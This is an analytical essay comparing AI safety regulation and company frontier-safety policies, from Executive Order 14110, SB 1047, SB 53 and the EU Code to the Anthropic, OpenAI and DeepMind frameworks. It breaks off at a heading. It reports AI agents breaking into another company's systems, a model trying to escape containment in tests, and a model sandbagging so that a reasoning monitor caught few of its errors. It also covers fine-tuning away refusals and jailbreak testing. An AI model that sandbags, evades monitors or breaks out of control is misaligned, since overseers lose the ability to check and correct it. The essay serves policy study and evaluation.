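President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) in October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

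A model met the definition if it "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance, whether or not it already did. Models qualified "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against misuse, so refusals and filters did not exempt them. The order still allowed for defences outside the model, and another part of it required officials to draw up a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

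The Commerce Department had to require companies developing or planning to develop a model that met the definition to tell the government about their training runs and how they protected the model's parameters from theft. The companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and describe what they had done to make the model safer. Those safeguards did not affect which companies had to report.

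It makes sense for the definition to disregard safeguards. If safeguards could exempt a model, only developers who admitted that their filters were weak would have to report, and the government would never get to check the filters that other developers trusted.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a more practical reason in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but training away its refusals often cost only a few hundred. He also called the three dangers in the definition "somewhat speculative", although the best models had shown early signs of the relevant abilities.

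The EPA's chemical rule similarly does not let a plant owner count an automatic valve as a safeguard. But the EPA can specify a release of a set number of tonnes in ten minutes, and nobody had an equally exact test for "easily modified" or "high levels of performance". The order therefore used the amount of computing as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. In practice, the wording about safeguards mattered little in determining who reported under these thresholds. Scharre cited leaked information that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold.

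The duty was also light. As Scharre pointed out, companies did not need approval to release a model, and the order did not specify what would happen if the government found their safeguards inadequate. This makes the broad definition easier to defend. A developer with excellent safeguards would have had to file a report that turned out to be unnecessary, but the mistake would have been much more serious if the same definition had triggered a ban.

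President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had not finished it, so the order did little to show whether such reports would expose weak safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Officials still select models by what they can do, using a classified test of hacking ability to decide which count as "covered", but companies can choose whether to submit those models for a government review of up to 30 days.

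### SB 1047 and modification by other people

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill with heavier duties. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and later versions added a minimum computing cost of $100 million.

The April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) relied on the idea of a "hazardous capability". This meant that people could use the model to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks, or some comparable harm, and that doing so would be significantly harder without such a model. The capability counted "even if the hazardous capability would not manifest but for fine tuning" and other changes made by outside experts who were trying to bring it out. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished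 model on new data.)

Before training began, the developer had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude such a capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modification of the model. If it could, it was exempt from most of the duties. Otherwise, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. It could still release the model if its safeguards left no unreasonable risk of someone using the capability to cause a critical harm.

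Under the April draft, safeguards therefore counted in deciding whether a model could be sold, but not in deciding which developers had duties. This is sensible, but developers had to work out whether a model would give them duties before it existed. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer can only find out what a model can do by training and testing it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which handled the bill in June, agreed that this was confusing. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), explains that the committee removed the exemption, so that every developer above the computing threshold would have duties. The committee also deleted the term "hazardous capability" and, with it, the clause about outside experts. It presented this deletion as tidying up, since the bill had been using two terms for much the same thing.

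The version of the bill that the California Legislature passed in August would have required the developer to have a testing procedure, "which takes safeguards into account as appropriate", to find out whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would also have had to describe how it assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include removing a model's safeguards, so testing only the finished product would not have been enough.

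A model might refuse every question about weapons, yet an expert could retrain it for $300 to give dangerous help. Such a model has a hazardous capability under the April text, whatever its developer does to protect it. The August text lets the developer argue that the retraining is unlikely. That argument may succeed if the parameters are on well-guarded servers, but it should fail if anyone can download them.

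The drafters also limited a developer's responsibility for changes that others made to its model. Anyone who retrained the model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result, and below that limit the original developer remained responsible. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's behaviour after that much retraining. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour began to change after retraining on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), while leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The original developer would therefore be responsible for almost any retraining that removes refusals. The committee kept the limit and arranged for a new state agency to revise it from 2027.

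Under the final text, a fine-tuned copy below the limit counts as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. By Scharre's figures, removing refusals would cost a tiny fraction of that, so the definition, read literally, excludes the cheapest and most worrying modification. This may have been a drafting error, which no court ever had to resolve. The duty to assess the risks of fine-tuning would have covered some of the gap.

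### Harms that had not happened

The committee acknowledged that the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It thought the model behind ChatGPT at the time could possibly cause a critical harm, but was unlikely to. Supporters thought this was the right time to legislate. In its analysis, the committee quoted CNAS's warning that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late, and added that developers already claimed to carry out most of the assessments.

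Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose who opposed the bill, told Wiener that it focused too much on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation and discrimination. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses, and that developers could be liable for failing to foresee what other people did with their models. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher with her own start-up, had argued that the bill would harm American innovation.

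AI companies were on both sides of the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists Anthropic, Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety and the editorial board of the *Los Angeles Times* as supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi as opponents. The sides in the 2019 Facebook debate also stayed the same, with Russell and Bengio supporting the bill and LeCun opposing it.

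By August, the bill's largest civil penalties applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so developers risked less over purely hypothetical harm than the argument implied. But they still could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and deciding whether a model did so required them to judge harms that nobody had yet seen.

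Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

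His point about small models is good. Biden's order had addressed it by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models, and SB 1047 had nothing similar. But that point supports covering more models, while his point about basic functions supports covering fewer. That second point also fits this kind of harm badly. A chatbot that helps with recipes and homework is not in a high-risk setting, but a would-be poisoner can use it too, and someone who steals the model can use it in any setting.

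Newsom objected to acting on this scale without better evidence. He thought there was a problem to solve, and he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not complain that the bill ignored safeguards, and the version that reached his desk no longer ignored them.

### What SB 53 kept

According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), the governor planned to get that evidence with help from Li and other experts. Their report came out in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

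| | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question about a model | Could experts bring out a hazardous capability? | Does it pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm? | Does it cross the developer's own thresholds for catastrophic risk? |
| Do safeguards count? | Only in deciding on release | "As appropriate" | The developer explains its own method |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden by this law |
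| Ability to shut the model down | Required unless the developer can exclude a hazardous capability | Required | Not required |

SB 53 kept the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, whistleblower protections and the reporting of serious incidents, but dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Large developers must instead publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and noted that the bill set no specific standards for the disclosures. In an earlier analysis, the committee also listed capability thresholds among the required disclosures, along with any mitigations developers apply when a model exceeds one.

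California thus stopped deciding whether to judge models with their safeguards on or off, and left the choice to the companies whose policies already contained such thresholds. A developer that tests its model only with every filter on can comply with SB 53 if it publishes that fact. Publication has some value because it lets outsiders criticise the method, but the state cannot make the company change it.

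The rules on incidents are in some ways more demanding than the rules on testing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, point out that developers must identify, respond to and report losses of control. Because these reports describe real events, they should gradually supply some of the evidence that Newsom found missing, though not in time for the first catastrophe.

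### The European Code

The European Union went back to testing and covered it in more detail than either American text. Its AI Act obliges the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The Act gives little detail about how to do this. Most of that is in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with models in this group.

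A signatory first has to write scenarios describing how its model could lead to harm for each systemic risk. Four risks are compulsory: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that these scenarios should then shape the tests. Even an unlikely scenario can be used this way.

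How much a scenario has to cover depends on unsettled definitions. Stix and colleagues compared the Code's definition of loss of control with the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. The report's definition requires that people have no clear way to regain control, while the Code's does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which people stopped, would arguably fit only the Code's definition. A company that had prepared only for an irreversible takeover would have overlooked this kind of incident, which came first.

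According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories testing a model must use methods at least as good as the state of the art to bring out what it can do, guard against its deceiving the testers, and match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. These measures include giving the model tools, more computing time, better prompts or further training. Small choices in testing can greatly change the result. If a model solves a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but someone who can try five times has a 67% chance of at least one success. The Institute found that published tests on weapons risks already included results based on five attempts.

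To help monitor a model after its release, signatories to the Code also give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version if the company has one. Suppose two models give no useful answers about nerve agents, one because it lacks the chemistry knowledge and the other because it refuses despite having extensive knowledge. An evaluator who saw only the public versions would rate them equally safe, even though a thief could remove the second model's safeguards and get useful answers.

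A signatory does not need independent evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find anyone qualified. The first exception avoids pointless work, but the second is more worrying because qualified evaluators are most likely to be scarce for new and unusual dangers.

Whether a model can go on sale is a separate decision. The company has to estimate the residual risk, leave a margin for error, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Suppose it accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and estimates the actual risk at 1 in 20,000. If the estimate could be five times too low, the actual risk could be 1 in 4,000, and the company should not proceed. The weak point is that each company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk and has an obvious interest in a lenient one.

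The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets a minimum for how much work a company must do. Signatories recognise that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A developer using a less advanced method must therefore show that it is good enough. Signatories also recognise that they must keep checking whether their safeguards work.

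The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That gives extra time to Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, but not to OpenAI's GPT-5, released five days after the cutoff. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Commission has had these powers for only two months, which is too short a time to tell how strictly it will use them or what it will do when it disagrees with a company's idea of acceptable risk.

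### Whether policy has to wait for evidence

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence is part of a wider argument about the role of evidence in AI policy. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and a large group of co-authors that included Li and Narayanan argue that policy should follow from a scientific understanding of which risks are real and which measures reduce them. They look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, so a model that repeats information found in any library adds little.

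Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence too, but argue that requiring a high standard of proof before any regulation leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold most of the relevant information and choose what to release, and there is no record to study for harms without a precedent. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also made the same demand for decades to delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors conclude that the first laws should produce evidence by requiring companies to register models, assess risks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work.

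The positions are closer than the titles suggest, because Bommasani and his co-authors also want policy to generate evidence, through testing before release, more openness and protection for outside researchers. Bommasani was a lead writer of the report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. That report accepts that evidence can include more than harm already done, and gives the example that people can reliably predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode.

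A record of harm is a poor guide to the risk of rare catastrophes. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 95% chance of five years without one. If the annual chance were 0.01%, five such years would be almost certain. A legislator would therefore learn almost nothing from five quiet years about which figure is right, even though one risk is a hundred times the other. Anyone who insists on demonstrated harm will wait a long time and get that evidence only after a catastrophe.

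Tests with safeguards removed fall somewhere in between, because they can show that a model is able to help with a weapon before anyone has used it to make one. Bommasani's side can fairly reply that risk also depends on how many people would try, whether they could do the laboratory work, and whether the safeguards would stop them. A test on a helpful-only model doesn't answer those questions, which is why the European Code has companies judge the remaining risk separately.

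Executive Order 14110 is defensible on either view. It covered dangers that one expert commentator on the order called speculative, but it only required companies to provide information. Opponents who wanted evidence of those dangers first would have been objecting to a way of gathering it.

SB 1047 is a harder case. Its tests, audits and incident reports would have produced much of the evidence that Newsom wanted, which supports the argument made by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell. The tests and incident reports would have started about a year before SB 53 took effect, and the audits in January 2026. But the bill also made developers liable and banned some releases because of harms that the committee thought existing models were unlikely to cause. Newsom could reasonably ask for more evidence for those parts. A California governor has to sign or veto an ordinary bill as a whole, so his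 veto also blocked the evidence-gathering.

His demand for evidence appears sincere, since a year later he signed a law to gather it. Support for gathering evidence is probably a good general test of sincerity, because someone who asks for proof of danger while opposing the reports, access and tests that could provide it is helping to make that proof unavailable.

SB 53 requires little beyond disclosure, so it avoids the dispute over who has the burden of proof. The dispute does arise under the European Code, because a company will eventually run the required tests and get an unclear result. The Code then requires the company to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, while by Newsom's reasoning the legislature would have to show that it is not. The Code's approach is easy to justify when the next step is another month of testing, but harder when it is keeping a useful model off the market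 indefinitely.

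## Company safety policies that set thresholds before safeguards are counted

SB 53 and the European Code both rely heavily on policies that AI companies write for themselves. Anthropic published the first of these in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three companies assess what a model could do without its safeguards to decide how strong those safeguards must be.

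### From a harm to a threshold

A company first names a harm it considers severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company then works out which model capabilities would make that harm much more likely. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is the ability to meaningfully help a novice with only a basic technical background create a known threat. Testers try to find out whether the model can give this help when it does not refuse. If it can, the company has to protect the model's parameters from theft and add safeguards against misuse before release. At a higher threshold, the company needs stronger safeguards before it can continue developing the model.

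A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why capability tests have to exclude the effect of refusals. OpenAI gave Astra, its most capable released model, 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in creating a biological threat. OpenAI set its warning level at 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra scored 63%, below that level, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. That is an upper limit, since Astra would presumably have got some of those questions wrong.

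The 90% score does not measure how likely an attack is. A company could get that score with excellent filters or with none, and in either case it would then have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

### Google DeepMind's foreseeable paths

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, are levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation". A developer therefore cannot keep a model below them by adding filters. To set a level, the company analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. For example, if an attack on a power grid required finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and staying undetected, a model that could do only two of these would be below the level.

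This keeps the testing manageable, but it covers only the paths somebody has foreseen. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, compares AI development to walking through a minefield. In this comparison, the companies have plans for avoiding the mines they can detect, and some are working on better detectors, but they have hardly any plan for the mines they cannot detect. The essay appeared in a series of personal views from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and all three writers think superintelligence would most likely end in disaster.

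DeepMind's February 2025 revision of its safety policy made general release depend on a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, for each critical level the model had reached. A governance body inside the company has to approve it. Collman and colleagues suggest adding "we believe" before "the model has reached", because nobody writes a safety case for a dangerous ability that the tests miss. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation and extended safety case reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company.

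DeepMind also warned in the February version that it might not adopt these measures unless other developers did. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added provisions about competitors to their own policies.

### Anthropic's levels

Anthropic modelled its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. In the 2023 version, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) covered the models available at the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited extent. If a model reached a level before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic would pause.

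Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues compared five companies' policies and found this promise in no other policy. They also found that Anthropic had removed it by March 2025 while keeping the commitment to pause. The loss matters because a company that has borrowed or hired on the assumption that its next model will arrive on time may be unable to afford a pause.

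Anthropic also redefined the levels as sets of protections, with separate capability thresholds that determine which set a model needs. To keep a model at the lower level, Anthropic has to make the case that the model is far enough from the threshold. If the tests leave Anthropic unsure, the model therefore needs stronger protections, even if no test has shown that it is dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model reached the threshold.

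Some of the evidence came from a trial in which people planned, on paper, how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, participants who had only the internet averaged about 25%, while those who also had a version of the model without safeguards averaged about 63%, roughly 2.5 times as high. Writing a plan is much easier than doing the laboratory work, so the trial could not show that participants would have succeeded in making a weapon.

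Anthropic added classifiers that check conversations in real time for help with such weapons, and a programme that pays people to report ways around them. It also introduced more than 100 security measures, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's parameters. In a hypothetical example, copying a terabyte would take just over two hours at a gigabit per second but about three months at a megabit per second, and the slower rate would give the company time to notice the theft. American and British government institutes tested the model before its release, but Anthropic itself decided that the protections met its standard.

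The precaution was reasonable because applying the protections unnecessarily would do much less harm than omitting them when they were needed. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, some chemists would have harmless questions blocked, and Anthropic would have spent money on security that it would probably need soon anyway. But the decision was also fairly easy because the protections were ready. If they had not been, the same uncertainty would have required a pause.

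### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is built around published safety plans and regular risk reports. It dropped the pledge to pause development whenever the company's safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

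Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Cotra had described the same pressure in 2022. The argument is strongest for a danger that any of several companies could cause. If three rivals are about to release models with the same ability and weaker filters, a fourth company that pauses delays only one of the four models, and it loses money and influence it could have used to improve safety.

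The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the company's own model. If Anthropic had a model that might escape its control, a pause would remove that risk however many competitors there were. A pledge to pause is also most useful when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when a rival is close behind. The new condition removes the pledge in those cases. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is about two months ahead when its committee votes on Agent-4, and a company in that position could easily decide that two months was not a significant lead.

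Anthropic can still pause if it chooses, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule and say that the company has broken it.

### OpenAI's two scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came closer than the other policies to showing unmitigated and residual risk side by side. Each model would get one score before safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and another after them in each of four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each score would be low, medium, high or critical.

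To score risk before safeguards, OpenAI planned to test models with specially written prompts, and to test versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. It called this the "worst known case". The word "known" is accurate, because somebody may later find a better way to bring out a dangerous ability. OpenAI would then run the same tests on the version with safeguards. In a made-up scorecard, a model's persuasion risk fell from medium to low because its safeguards made its writing no more persuasive than a poor article.

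The score before safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to guard a model against theft, which makes sense because a thief could run it without the filters. The score after safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release the model or keep developing it. In April 2025 the company replaced this second score with a judgement:

| Level reached without safeguards | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
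| High | Release only if safeguards bring the risk down to medium | Release only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Critical | Continue development only if safeguards bring the risk down to high | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

Under OpenAI's 2025 version, testers still use a model that hardly ever refuses. Staff then write a report that lists the ways a severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether to recommend release. The report is more informative than a single word such as "medium", but "medium" had a written definition that an outsider could use to dispute the score. In cybersecurity, for example, it meant a model that more than doubles the speed of attackers' key tasks. The word "sufficiently" in the 2025 version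 has no definition that an outsider could use in the same way.

OpenAI also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which it said had not affected its decisions in practice. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, arguing that the risk did not fit its new criteria and often needed society-wide solutions. It made nuclear and radiological threats a subject for research, partly because the necessary expertise is classified and the materials are hard to get.

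Another addition lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's 2026 exception, and the public announcement makes it easier to check. But if each company only has to be slightly better than the worst, safeguards could still get weaker across the industry.

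### What the policy obliges OpenAI to do

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what the 2025 framework demands, requests, encourages or allows. It finds that the framework requests tests in three areas and demands none. The chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations and can act without consulting it. OpenAI's board can reverse his decisions but is not required to.

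Most of this is correct, and it applies to almost any voluntary policy, since a policy's writers can change it. Some details are less convincing. Coggins and colleagues argue that OpenAI encourages the release of medium-capability models by deleting the word "medium", but the 2023 version already allowed their release. They also cite a May 2024 announcement to describe the chief executive as a leader of the board's safety committee, but he left the committee that September.

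A more specific gap is that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to Critical models, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out. A rule to halt until the company has written a standard is strict while there is none, but the company itself decides what the standard will require.

### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, much as Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 had reached Anthropic's own threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

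OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The 2023 version said "all software projects" instead of "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI's change lowered the bar and made the strictest duties apply earlier.

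Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI treated the score with caution because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used one from 2024 that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

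OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. This is strong evidence about two systems, but applying it to "many" takes some extrapolation. It was sensible to err on the side of caution, for the same reason as with Opus 4.

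These tests used different versions of the model. *Path to Astra* reports results on recent flaws for Astra with the access that OpenAI gives approved defenders, which is wider than an ordinary customer's. For some biological tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only model.

OpenAI then had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra attacking something on its own. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work.

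The second danger also exists before release, as the Hugging Face hack showed in July. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests modelled on that incident, and Astra never did. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra and isolated more of its research computers from the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that examines the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automatic checks. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a substantial overhead.

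Outsiders checked parts of this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. The non-profit SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute also ran tests. But OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI described a similar hypothetical case, in which staff forecast that a model will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months. The company stops training the model until safeguards reduce the risk to high, and a qualified outside auditor, if one can be found, confirms the reduction. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says only that it may have outsiders test safeguards when it thinks this is warranted.

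### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI's 2025 rule required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It resumed its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it formally declared Astra Critical.

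OpenAI can argue that by then it had specified the safeguards and put them in place. A critic can reply that *Path to Astra* lists individual safeguards without setting out a general Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether those safeguards meet it. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still promising a revision, and two weeks later it used the 2025 thresholds for the designation.

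The episode is partial evidence against Coggins and colleagues' pessimism. OpenAI delayed a valuable product and accepted what it called "great cost", although nothing in the policy could have forced it to. It is hard to say how much the policy influenced this decision, because the company had just discovered that its agents had broken into another company. A better test would be a model that crossed a threshold when no such incident had recently occurred.

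### The number nobody states

Collman and colleagues reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. They want companies to estimate the total risk to society, including risks nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the benefits. They point out that NASA publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would halt.

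They reviewed OpenAI's 2023 text. The 2025 version does require an assessment of residual risk but sets no limit on that risk, so their main complaint still applies. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, described the safeguards but not how likely they were to fail together.

The companies' best defence is that any figure they published would be close to a guess. Reactor experts' estimates in 1957 differed by a factor of up to 10,000. Collman and colleagues reply that an honest estimate with a very wide range would at least show how little anyone knows. They suspect that companies avoid publishing an estimate because it would make continued development look reckless, which is plausible but hard to prove.

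A company does not need an estimate to say what risk it would accept. It could set a limit, as signatories to the European Code must, and then argue about whether a given model meets it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit Californian and European law, has a section on deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable.

Thresholds also depend on models showing their full ability when tested. Collman and colleagues warn that capable models will probably be able to "sandbag", or do badly on purpose. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to answer questions about dangerous subjects wrongly and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging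 covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the tests show that it can sandbag but not whether it would do so unprompted.

The 2025 framework tells staff to either overcome sandbagging or use a cautious upper limit for the model's score. The upper limit worked for the 60 biology questions because OpenAI could see which ones Astra had refused and count them as correct. It could not do the same with deliberate mistakes unless it could tell them apart from unintentional ones.

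## OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

Most of OpenAI's safeguards work only while it runs its models on its own computers. In August 2025 the company released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone could download. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger one dangerous to see what an attacker could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and say that the results contributed to the decision to release the models.

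### Which safeguards survive publication

For most models, a scenario without the developer's safeguards is hypothetical, but a determined user of an open-weight model can bring it about. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them on their own machines. The developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence, but criminals can ignore it. Companies that host open models for paying customers know which models those customers use, so they can do some monitoring, though a careful attacker would go elsewhere.

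The downloaded model is trained to refuse unsafe requests, but users can undo that training. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further and rewarded it for complying, its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities. Other people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data ought to be more durable, because the user would have to find the material and teach it to the model. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. The cut seems to have had little effect, since o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had not had the same reduction, did about as well on biology as gpt-oss once neither refused. Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because an attacker who added biology data back might not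 gain much either. But they also list the filtered documents as something that could make the model more dangerous, so the question remained open.

Downstream defences, such as email filters and the screening of DNA orders, do not depend on the model. A realistic worst case for an open-weight model therefore assumes that the developer's safeguards are gone but these defences are still in place.

### What OpenAI tested

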